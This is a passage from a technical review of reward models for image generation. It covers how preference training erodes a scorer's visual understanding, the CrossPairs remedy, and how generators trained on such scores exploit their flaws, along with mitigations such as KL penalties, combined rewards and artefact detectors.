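PreferThinker did very well on simulated users, but their preferences are easy to infer. Each simulated user's tastes are words from a fixed list of 288, and the same words were used to generate the images. On 894 real users, PreferThinker did no better than PickScore, which uses no information about the individual user.

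The researchers explain that Pick-a-Pic's labels reflect general preferences, and that PickScore was trained on this dataset. But each label is one user's choice. If personal taste had determined many of those choices, a good profile should have given PreferThinker an advantage. Either the profile misses what people care about, or Pick-a-Pic users chose mainly for reasons most people share, such as how well the image matched the prompt.

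### Adapting to the prompt and image

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward-Flex, a scorer that adapts its criteria to the prompt and the two images it is comparing. Despite the paper's title, the scorer receives no information about the user. It always considers the match with the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, and writes specific criteria under each heading. It can also add a heading. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical beast, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to check whether the scene showed any healing. It then picks the better image under each heading and overall.

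The scorer's image training began with 50,000 pairs from HPDv3. GPT-5.2 wrote example assessments for most of them. In a second stage, the scorer wrote two assessments of each pair, and training favoured the one that agreed with the human label. If both agreed with the label, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choice.

| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
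|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think (fixed criteria) | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 73.4% | 69.2% |

UnifiedReward-Flex improves modestly on UnifiedReward-Think, and part of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the flexible criteria. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward-Flex as the reward raised its score on a prompt-following test from 59.4 to 74.0, compared with 68.9 when UnifiedReward-Think was the reward.

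If the fans of bold and muted colours typed the same prompt, UnifiedReward-Flex could not give them different answers. It can learn that storytelling matters more in one picture and anatomy in another, which should help with Guo and colleagues' unusual requests. But the labels still come from HPDv3's raters, so it still reproduces their judgement, adjusted for each picture.

### Defects and taste

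A single average rating is enough for many purposes. Hall and colleagues found that raters in all three regions tended to agree when one image had much lower visual quality, and agreed less when both were good. Almost everyone would object to a six-fingered hand in a portrait, or to an image that leaves out a bicycle the prompt asked for. For flaws like these, the average is a fair target, and most disagreement is probably due to carelessness.

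The same visual feature can be a defect in one image and a matter of taste in another. Blur is usually a fault, but a photographer may use it to show speed. Guo and colleagues concede that low clarity, one of the 12 qualities they varied, might count as a technical flaw, and they treat the others as matters of style. The user's intention seems to be a better guide than the feature itself, since an effect is a defect if the user didn't want it. Guo and colleagues accept majority taste as a default when a user hasn't specified a style, as long as an explicit request overrides it.

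Asking people to judge the same images again is a practical way to tell noise from differences in taste. If people contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict one another, their disagreement is noise, and averaging removes it. Disagreement between people who each repeat their own choices is a difference in taste, and averaging their judgements loses the information about who prefers what.

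### Holding out raters

Scorers are usually tested on images kept out of training, but often the same people have rated both the training and the test images. Such a test doesn't measure how well the scores fit anyone else's judgement. In a small example of checking against a different person, Ji and colleagues compared each of their three raters of art prints with the consensus of the other two, and found agreement on 70%, 77% and 72% of pairs. These figures suggest how well a scorer that had perfectly learned two people's consensus would predict a third person's judgements.

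A larger version of this test would split both the raters and the images. The developer trains the scorer on one group's judgements, then has both that group and a group of new raters judge new images. If the scorer predicts 75% of the training raters' choices and 68% of the new raters' choices, it has learned something particular to the training raters. Leaving everyone from one region or age group out of the training data shows how well the scorer predicts that group's choices without having learned from them.

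With 40 held-out raters and 50 choices each, the overall accuracy has a standard error of at least one percentage point. For a single rater, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so a list of the raters whose choices the scorer predicts least accurately would be unreliable.

The developer also needs to check that a personalised scorer uses the individual rater's taste. The developer gives it 20 earlier choices by a held-out rater and has it predict that rater's next 50, then has it predict the same 50 from 20 choices by somebody else. If accuracy stays the same, the scorer isn't using the rater's taste.

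LAPIS, a public collection of ratings of 11,723 artworks, would suit such tests. According to *AesBiasBench* (2025), 552 people rated the works, with an average of 24 ratings per work, and the data includes their age, gender, nationality, education and interest in art. Each person gave about 510 ratings on average, so developers could hold out 100 people and still train on about 230,000 ratings. They could also compare the scorer's accuracy for art enthusiasts and for people with little interest in art.

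## What does the base model lose when it is trained on preferences?

Training on human preferences teaches a model to score images by what people like, but its scores then reflect less of its existing ability to count objects, match colours to things and tell left from right. Su and colleagues measured this loss and found a way to avoid much of it.

### One image, two descriptions

The two images in a preference pair differ in many ways at once, so accuracy on such pairs doesn't show how well a scorer understands a picture. Su and colleagues kept the image fixed instead. They turned the questions of existing visual tests into pairs of descriptions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often a scorer gave the right one the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of HPSv3 and of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hasn't been fine-tuned to score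 images and is scored here by its probability of "Yes".

| Test | What is wrong in the wrong description | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | same things, different arrangement | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| SugarCrepe, add | an extra object or attribute | 98.3 | 79.9 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | a different object or attribute | 95.4 | 78.2 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | attributes exchanged between objects | 95.7 | 72.1 |
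| CV-Bench, relations | position | 89.2 | 79.1 |
| WhatsUp | position | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| CV-Bench, counts | number | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| CountBench | number, up to ten | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Human preferences (ImageReward) | | 56.6 | 66.8 |

HPSv3 is about 10 points better than its base model at predicting human preferences, but it is 16.6 points worse on Winoground, 17 to 24 points worse on the SugarCrepe tests and 11 points worse on WhatsUp. On SugarCrepe it also does worse than ImageReward, a much smaller scorer from 2023, which was right 96.1% of the time when the wrong description had something added.

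Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 started from, but Ma and colleagues say it started from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of the gap may therefore come from improvements between the two Qwen versions rather than damage from preference training.

Su and colleagues also trained their own scorer, so the claim doesn't depend on HPSv3. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ImageReward's comparisons alone. Its accuracy on human preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on WhatsUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%. They then repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, which has a different language model and processes images differently. Its understanding score fell by 6.7 points, while its preference accuracy rose by only 2.7 points.

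### Gone, or missing from the score?

The fixed-image test shows whether visual knowledge affects the score, but the model may still have knowledge that the score doesn't reflect. Training on ordinary preference pairs leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. The test compares scores for two different prompts, so a difference between their zero points can produce a wrong answer even if the scorer processes the image correctly.

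The linear head that produces the score may also contribute to the apparent loss, since it starts with random weights. Su and colleagues found that versions saved early in training understood pictures worse than later ones, and they conclude that the forgetting isn't simply overfitting. But the early versions would also do worse if the head had not yet learned to use what the model recognizes.

Other kinds of fine-tuning show more clearly that a model can retain an ability it seems to have lost. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained models on narrow tasks such as counting and tracked their accuracy on eight general tests. After training on counting, one model captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more probability a model assigned to number words in captions, the more accuracy it lost elsewhere (a rank correlation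 of 0.84), and some of that accuracy returned when the model next learned a different task. So a good part of the forgetting was a tendency to answer in numbers, much like the level words that appear in Q-Align's other answers.

Training for robot control can have a more extreme effect. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), it reduced Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, regardless of how well it could still recognize objects.

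When the scores are used to pick or reward images, knowledge that the model retains but doesn't use in scoring is no more useful than knowledge it has lost. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because retained knowledge should be easier to recover.

### Remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried the usual ways of protecting a model during fine-tuning. For their standard scorer, they train a linear head and the last nine layers of the language model, which hold about a third of its weights. The image encoder stays frozen.

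They also tried replacing full training of those nine layers with low-rank adapters of rank 8 and rank 2, and training only the last four layers. All three versions preserved slightly more understanding than full training but predicted preferences slightly less well, and none came close to the base model's understanding. Limiting the size of the change apparently doesn't help much if the data still push the score towards the wrong features.

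**Merging weights.** Here the final weights are a mixture of the base model's and the fine-tuned model's:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{tuned}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between the two models' weights. Merging was meant to combine the strengths of both, but preference accuracy was highest without it, and understanding was lower than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, especially when $\lambda$ was small. Su and colleagues point out that the theory behind merging covers only the fine-tuning task, so it gives no guarantee about other abilities. The head may add to the problem, because it comes from the fine-tuned scorer but is applied to the hidden states of a model closer to the base.

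**Tuning the probability of "Yes"** kept most of the base model's understanding, which stayed near its original level early in training and declined only mildly later. Preference accuracy was about 2 points lower. A likely reason is that the difference between two probabilities has a narrow range.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest another option, training only the attention projections (the matrices that determine how information moves between tokens). Su and colleagues didn't try this. On Qwen2.5-VL, training the whole language model raised accuracy on the new tasks by 16.8 points but lowered it on the general tests by 24.6. Training only the attention projections raised accuracy on the new tasks by 16.1 points without lowering it on the general tests. However, these tasks had correct answers. A scorer trained this way on preference pairs could still learn to ignore the prompt if ignoring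 it predicts people's choices.

Low-rank adapters worked better in *Actions as Language* (2025), which credits them with most of the protection against forgetting in a robot model that expresses its movements in words. Perhaps adapters are enough when the model still answers in words, as it did before, rather than through a scoring head. The projected gradients in *HPSv3++* address a different kind of forgetting, the loss of what a scorer learned from older preference pairs.

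### How beauty becomes a shortcut

Su and colleagues blame the training pairs, in which the image that matches the prompt better is often also better-looking. A scorer can therefore predict many choices from looks alone.

Suppose the prompt is "a red mug with black liquid". One image is a glossy photograph that matches the prompt, and the other is a dull photograph of a black mug with red liquid. A scorer that ignores the prompt and rewards gloss gives them scores of 2 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores give the first image an 88% chance of being preferred. The size of the loss gradient for each score is one minus that probability, or 0.12, so the pair has little further effect on training, even though the scorer ignores whether the mug or the liquid is red.

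Now take the glossy photograph alone and pair its correct description with "a black mug with red liquid". The same scorer gives 2 to both. Its predicted probability is 50% and the push is 0.5, and more gloss can't reduce the loss. The image's average score over all prompts, $a(x)$, cancels out, which leaves only the part that depends on the description, $m(x,c)$. For a correct description $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$,

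$$r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l) = m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l).$$

With $P$ for the predicted probability that the correct description wins, a training step moves the weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_\phi L = (1-P)\,\nabla_\phi\big[m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l)\big].$$

Only a change in how the score depends on the description can lower the loss.

Su and colleagues call these examples CrossPairs. Their algebra still allows $m$ to contain a part that depends on the words alone. That part cancels in ordinary pairs, because both images share a prompt, but not in CrossPairs. A scorer could, for example, learn that "two dogs" is a more common description than "three dogs", so it's important to test the result on ordinary pairs too.

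Reward models for text take similar shortcuts. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question and keeping only the worked solution generally changed the scores little. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a training signal based on how well the prompt's intent can be recovered from the answer. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test for text reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

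### The training mix

The final mix has 157,209 pairs, 24% of them CrossPairs.

| Source | Pairs | How the description becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 119,765 | not applicable: ordinary pairs |
| TallyQA (photographs) | 10,318 | the count changes by one |
| SpatialSense (photographs) | 9,712 | "left" becomes "right", and so on |
| CLEVR (rendered shapes) | 8,750 | two objects exchange attributes |
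| VSR (photographs) | 6,664 | "above" becomes "under", and so on |
| ColorSwap (generated images) | 2,000 | two objects exchange colours |

The proportions follow from the sizes of the sources. Su and colleagues didn't test whether other proportions would work better, or whether a larger preference dataset would need more CrossPairs.

Here are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model, in percent:

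| Test | Base model | Human pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageReward) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Average of all eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

The average returns almost to the base model's level with no loss of preference accuracy, but the recovery is uneven. Counting improved well beyond the base model, which raises the average. On the six tests that don't involve counting, the average fell from 90.0% to 80.9%, then rose to 86.8%, regaining about two-thirds of the loss. On CV-Bench's relations, the scorer with CrossPairs did worse than the one without, even though more than 16,000 of the new pairs are about spatial relations.

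Su and colleagues also tried the same material as ordinary questions and answers, such as a question about a count followed by the number, alongside the human pairs. Average understanding was 82.2% and preference accuracy was 65.2%. So over half of the improvement in understanding came from including the material, and the rest came from putting it in pairs. The pairs train the head that produces the score, whereas the questions train the part of the model that produces words.

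Adding general questions has given mixed results in other work too. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that it preserved general knowledge in models trained to reason about images, but in *TwinBrainVLA* an equal mix of general questions and robot data did not stop the decline.

### Does the score choose better images?

CrossPairs closely resemble the visual tests, so part of the improvement could come from practice with the format. MJ-Bench is a better check because each of its pairs shows two generated images for one prompt. Training on CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench's prompt-matching section from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on pairs about actions rose from 61.5% to 68.4% even though none of the wrong descriptions had targeted actions, so the scorer had evidently learned more than a preference for certain wordings.

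GenEval tests image generators on prompts that specify objects, colours, positions and counts. Su and colleagues report that GenEval accuracy was on average 4.0% higher when the new scorer picked the best of several images than when other scorers did. This average seems to include all the other scorers, even weak ones. With 50 images to choose from, the new scorer reached 64.5% on SD-Turbo and 78.1% on FLUX.1-Schnell, 2.1 and 2.4 points above the best other scorer, which on FLUX was plain CLIP. With only four or eight images, its lead over the best other scorer was within sampling noise.

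In generator training, the average gain was 5.5%. With the new scorer as its reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% after 50 rounds. When the reward was the version trained only on human pairs, the generator fell from about 46% after ten rounds to about 39% after 50. The two scorers have the same accuracy on ImageReward's test, so that test did not predict this difference. Su and colleagues deliberately used settings that made the starting images poor. With normal settings, the generator would have had less room to improve.

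The images stayed about as attractive, as measured by the LAION aesthetic predictor. The average score for Stable Diffusion was 6.42 with either scorer. For SANA, another generator, it was 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without.

A published example shows what can go wrong when a reward gives too little weight to the prompt. The prompt asked for a logo in a flat vector illustration style on a white background, but the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. Su and colleagues report that HPSv3 tends to push generators towards such portraits, with conventionally attractive faces, whatever the prompt. For "a photo of four stop signs", only the generator trained with CrossPairs drew four, though some were distorted. These pictures were selected, but the logo is the kind of error we would expect a scorer for looks to encourage.

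### Scoring and describing

Scorers trained on mean opinion scores can also lose the ability to explain what is wrong with a picture. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-SiT* that Q-Align, which was trained only to score images, was much worse at answering questions about blur, noise and lighting. They attribute this to two causes. Scoring requires only an overall judgment, so a model can learn it without examining the details, and the training answers all have the same form.

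The Q-SiT model learns both tasks from three kinds of data: rated photographs, people's descriptions of image quality turned into questions and answers, and general conversations about images. To find a good mixture, its developers trained a half-billion-parameter model on many different mixtures, fitted a curve to the results and used the best ratio, 1 to 2.5 to 1.04, for the 7-billion-parameter model. The search took 720 GPU-hours, ten times as many as training the final model. A short instruction before each grading question identifies the task.

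| Training data | Scoring (average of SRCC and PLCC) | Questions about quality, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and general data | 0.800 | 75.4% |
| Ratings and general data | 0.857 | 72.1% |
| All three, without the chosen ratio | 0.855 | 73.2% |
| All three, full method | 0.861 | 75.6% |

Descriptions preserved the ability to answer questions, but they added only 0.004 to scoring. Q-SiT's advantage over Q-Align on unfamiliar images is therefore more likely to come from its stronger base model than from the knowledge in the descriptions, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute it. Before fine-tuning, Q-SiT's base model averaged 0.781 on the scoring tests and Q-Align's averaged 0.586. On the generated images of AGIQA-3K, Q-SiT's base model had an SRCC of 0.768 before fine-tuning, higher than the fine-tuned Q-Align's 0.727.

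You et al. found that training DeQA-Score's model on both ratings and descriptions, rather than ratings alone, lowered its SRCC from 0.953 to 0.810 on KADID-10k and from 0.934 to 0.816 on SPAQ. They suspect that the descriptions' varied vocabulary confused the model, which had to grade in five fixed words. *Q-Ponder* (2025) also observes that models good at describing quality often score inconsistently, and *iDETEX* (2025) asks for the score in a separate question because naming the defects at the same time interferes with scoring.

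Training on ratings helped, however, when training on descriptions followed it. A model that learned to score images and then to describe them answered 72.6% of questions about quality correctly, compared with 61.6% for one trained only on descriptions. This is consistent with the decline in Q-Align, which had no training on descriptions after it learned to score. A team that wants one model to do both can therefore teach scoring first, but it has to check that the model still scores well after the second stage.

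### When the loss matters

If a model only grades the sharpness and noise of photographs, most of what it loses in training doesn't matter. The versions of Q-SiT with and without descriptions differed by 3.5 points on questions about quality, but their scores hardly differed.

The versions with and without CrossPairs tied at 66.3% on ImageReward's test, even though predicting human choices between generated images should require more understanding. On Pick-a-Pic they scored 63.6% and 63.2%, a difference of two pairs in 500. Most of the choices in these tests apparently don't depend on a careful reading of the prompt. When Su and colleagues used the two versions to pick the best of several images, the one without CrossPairs was only slightly worse, and not for every generator.

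The loss matters most when the score is needed to detect a specific mistake, such as a missing object or the wrong number of signs, and especially when the score is used to train a generator. Using the score to select images only picks from what the generator already makes, but training on it can shift all of the generator's output towards mistakes the score doesn't detect. A developer can check for the loss without hiring raters by running the fixed-image test before and after fine-tuning. Adding pairs of images for the same prompt keeps shifts between prompts from distorting the result. If the scorer is an intact base model with removable adapters, the developer can also switch off the adapters and ask the original model about objects and counts.

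## What happens when an image generator is trained to raise the score?

When developers test how well a scorer predicts human choices, the scores don't affect the test images. But training changes the generator to raise its scores, so its images drift away from the ones people labelled. They drift towards images that people like, but also towards ones that the scorer overrates. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of such training, warns that a scorer can match people well on ordinary images and still mislead a generator under sustained optimization.

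A perfect test result can hide the problem. Suppose people like stronger colours up to a point, and their liking for an image with colour strength $x$ is $2x - x^2$. All the labelled images have an $x$ between 0 and 1, where people always prefer stronger colours. A scorer that has learned the rule "score = $x$" ranks every pair of these images correctly.

| Colour strength | Score | People's liking |
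|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

A generator trained on this score improves until $x$ reaches 1, then gets steadily worse while its score keeps rising. No test on the labelled images could reveal the error. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards for robots, notes that ranking accuracy imperfectly predicts what happens after optimization. Su and colleagues' two image scorers had the same accuracy on human preferences, but one improved a generator and the other damaged it.

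### One round of training

Many recent studies use a method that Liu, Liu and colleagues described in *Flow-GRPO* (2025). One round works like this:

1. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, each from different random noise.
2. The reward model scores every image.
3. The program compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage:
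$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its original version.
5. The adjusted generator makes the next group.

Step 4 depends on how likely each image was. Many current generators use a fixed calculation to turn starting noise into an image, so the same noise always produces the same image. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little random noise at each step of the calculation. To save time, it also uses 10 steps per image during training instead of the usual 40.

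Suppose four images of the city flooded with ice cream score 10.0, 10.2, 10.4 and 11.0. Their average is 10.4 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, which suits reward models trained on preference pairs, since their zero point is arbitrary. But making the differences ten times smaller doesn't change the advantages either, so scores of 10.00, 10.02, 10.04 and 10.10 would push the generator just as strongly towards the fourth image, even if people couldn't tell the four apart.

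Training gives the generator many chances to produce images that the reward model scores wrongly. In the Arena study, Ban and colleagues used a related method with 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt in each round, so the reward model scored 172,800 images over 150 rounds.

### A rising score and worse images

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, once with their Arena reward model and once with PickScore. The score kept rising in both cases. After every 30 rounds, they measured quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders.

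With the Arena reward, the trained generator won 50.7% of comparisons at its best (95% confidence interval 48.0% to 53.3%), which is no clear improvement, and later versions did worse. With PickScore, the generator was already behind at the first check, and its best result was 46.1%. Gemini also judged prompt-following and appearance separately. Under the Arena reward, appearance stayed at least as good as the original generator's, but prompt-following fell below the original's and kept declining as training favored appearance over requested content.

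These verdicts come from an AI judge. A second judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed about which reward was worse, giving the Arena version 41.7% and the PickScore version 51.7%. The damage was clearer on a second generator, Ideogram-4, even though its training also rewarded rendering text correctly. Gemini preferred the trained version in only 26.6% of comparisons with the Arena reward and 33.4% with PickScore.

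Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, on HPSv2, on an object detector that checks whether requested objects are present, on a multimodal LLM fine-tuned to judge the match with the prompt, and on HPSv2 and the detector together. GPT-4o then graded the images. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

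| Reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Multimodal LLM judging the match | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

HPSv2 made the images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt, with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The detector and the multimodal LLM led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave better results than either alone, though the images still looked oversaturated.

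The 1-billion-parameter version improved on all three measures under every reward, including realism under HPSv2. A weak generator apparently has so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps. With HPSv2, however, the small generator's results began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps.

Hong and colleagues found structural artefacts under every reward, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They conclude that generators exploit the rewards' failure to detect such errors. However, their measurements show only that none of the rewards meaningfully reduced artefacts during training, and the original generator may already have made many of them. Training methods can also add artefacts of their own. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that reduces these by removing excess randomness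 from image generation during training.

### People nobody asked for

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward model built from the same generator, rather than from a multimodal LLM. The labels came from HPDv3. They used PickScore only as an independent check, not for training. At first, both PickScore and the training reward rose. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated.

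By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it had drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. In a similar example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person to a picture of a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball.

HPSv3 also learned from HPDv3, but Su and colleagues saw it push generators towards photorealistic portraits rather than anime. The Arena reward also caused a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. So the direction of the drift is hard to predict from the labels alone.

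Some failures appear only when several images for the same prompt are compared. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the original model, image quality did not decline, but the images for each prompt became much less varied. An average score can't detect this, because each image may be good by itself.

A loss of variety also makes the images harder to score. *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for a prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as training went on. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the advantages, but it also magnifies any errors in the scores. If the scorer's random error stays at 0.5 points, for example, that error's share of the variance in the scores rises from 22% to 37%, so a larger part of each update comes from noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image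 Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP and HPSv2.1, whose scores for images from one prompt barely differ.

*CAST* (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong generators and found that PickScore's standard deviation was less than 5% of its average, compared with 18% to 23% for GenEval 2, which checks requested details one by one. Such findings are easy to overstate, because a percentage of the average means little for a score with an arbitrary zero point. The useful comparison is between the differences in score and the errors in those differences.

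### Staying close to the original generator

The oldest remedy is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for leaving the original generator. If training maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times this penalty, the best possible generator has a known form:

$$p(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

Each additional point in an image's score multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose 1% of the original generator's images contain a flaw that the scorer overrates by 3 points, and all the other images get the same score.

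| $\beta$ | Images with the flaw after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 80% |

A strong penalty limits the flaw but never removes it. Because the formula contains only the score, the penalty works even if no one has identified the exploit, but it would hold back a real improvement just as much.

Experiments disagree about how large that trade-off is. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a detector-based reward to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, with hardly any change in image quality on other prompts. With a suitable penalty, their generator took longer to train but reached the same reward as without one, so the penalty was not just equivalent to stopping training early. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking in a smaller FLUX.2 model without lowering any final reward. But in the study where images drifted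 toward anime, the penalty and clipping only delayed the hacking. Training on the preference score alone also failed in the Arena study, even though its standard settings include a small penalty.

Two newer methods try to make these limits more selective. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty mainly where the reward is uncertain, so the generator can still explore elsewhere. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) corrects the clipping rule, which can fail to limit updates as intended. At similar training scores, generators trained with the corrected rule did better on a separate score than those trained with the ordinary rule. Some of the latter had begun to produce images with stripes or images filled with text. Neither method needs a description of the exploit, but both still need a reward that generally rises as images improve.

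### Several rewards at once

Adding rewards together helps if they miss different flaws. If a change raises the preference score by 1 and lowers the prompt-matching score by 2, an equal-weight sum falls, so training discourages the change. If the prompt-matching score drops by only 0.5, the sum rises and training still encourages the change. A flaw that neither reward detects does not lower the sum.

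In the Arena study, the choice of rewards mattered more than their number. Ban and colleagues retrained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's match score, and adds object and text rewards in two of its five stages. Gemini chose the retrained model's images over the original's in 29.0% of comparisons, far less often than after training on the Arena reward alone. Training on the Arena reward and a checklist of what the prompt asks for raised the figure to 58.9%, while the checklist alone got 36.6%. In published examples, the images lost detail and left out styles and scenery that the prompts had asked for.

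Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute the weakness of weighted sums to the use of a single target score for all prompts. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest attainable score varied from prompt to prompt. They argue that pushing every prompt towards the same high score forces the generator to raise some scores without improving the images. However, their formula subtracts the rewards from a constant target, and a constant doesn't affect any training step. A better description of the problem is that training continues to reward higher scores after a prompt's images are as good as they can be.

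Their method gives training a stopping point. For each prompt, the generator first makes a set of images, and the program keeps those that no other image beats on every reward. Training then moves the scores of other images towards those of the kept images. For reward models that predict human choices well, the program updates the set during training so that the target can rise.

People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons. Yet only 48.0% of images beat the baseline on both of two rewards, and 17.1% beat it on all four. The average score on every reward can therefore rise even though few images improve on all of them.

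For less accurate reward models, Ba and colleagues add a detector based on GPT-4o. They collect slightly damaged images from each reward model's past failures and have a model summarize the warning signs. If the detector finds those signs during training, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. This can catch a failure early only if it resembles a past one.

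### A small artefact detector

Hong and colleagues first checked whether existing scorers could recognize artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artefacts and one without, and counted how often each scorer preferred the clean image. A tie counted as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% | 0 |
| DeQA-Score | 51% | 0 |
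| HPSv2 | 53% | 0 |
| Object detector | 58% | 143 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 2 |

DeQA-Score's result is unsurprising, since it learned from photographs, which can be blurred or noisy but rarely contain a person with three arms.

ArtifactReward, their own detector, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without fine-tuning, to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using about 200 example images to see where the answers were wrong. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate surrealism. If the test pairs overlap with the images used to choose the wording, the 80% figure is probably too high.

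Adding ArtifactReward to the 7-billion-parameter generator's training raised GPT-4o's realism grade, whichever other reward was used. The gain was largest with HPSv2, from 0.475 to 0.661. The aesthetics grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, and the match with the prompt hardly changed. Some of the aesthetic loss may be desirable because the colours also became less saturated, but human judges would have to confirm that.

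The detector has to be trained on examples of the general kind of defect, but not on the exact image a future generator will make. It detects malformed hands and rackets better than a perfectly drawn person the prompt didn't ask for. Training the generator could also produce images that fool the detector, because the detector is a model that makes errors.

### Telling the scorer how far training has gone

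HPSv3++ tries to keep the reward model useful as the generator changes. Besides the image and prompt, the reward model receives a number for the stage of training, which rises from 0.3 to 1 during a run. A small network uses this number and its own estimate of the generator's capability to rescale and shift the features from which the reward model computes its score.

The standard deviation of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during training, while HPSv3's fell. The researchers trained HPSv3++ to spread its scores more widely, especially at later stages, so the rise isn't evidence of better judgement. On the same Qwen-Image pictures, changing only the stage number from 0 to 1 raised the standard deviation from 0.99 to 1.21. A uniform stretch like this doesn't affect the advantages, because the program divides it out. The stage number can help only if it changes the order of the images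 or the relative distances between their scores.

The human test is more informative. The researchers trained Qwen-Image once with each reward model, keeping all other settings the same. Twelve people compared the two versions' images on 100 prompts and preferred those from the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at most about four points, so the preference is clear. However, nobody compared either version with the original Qwen-Image. The training settings were also aggressive, and the researchers found the visual differences less obvious with milder ones.

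Automatic measures give a mixed picture. GenEval figures are percentages, and CLIP's score measures the match with the prompt.

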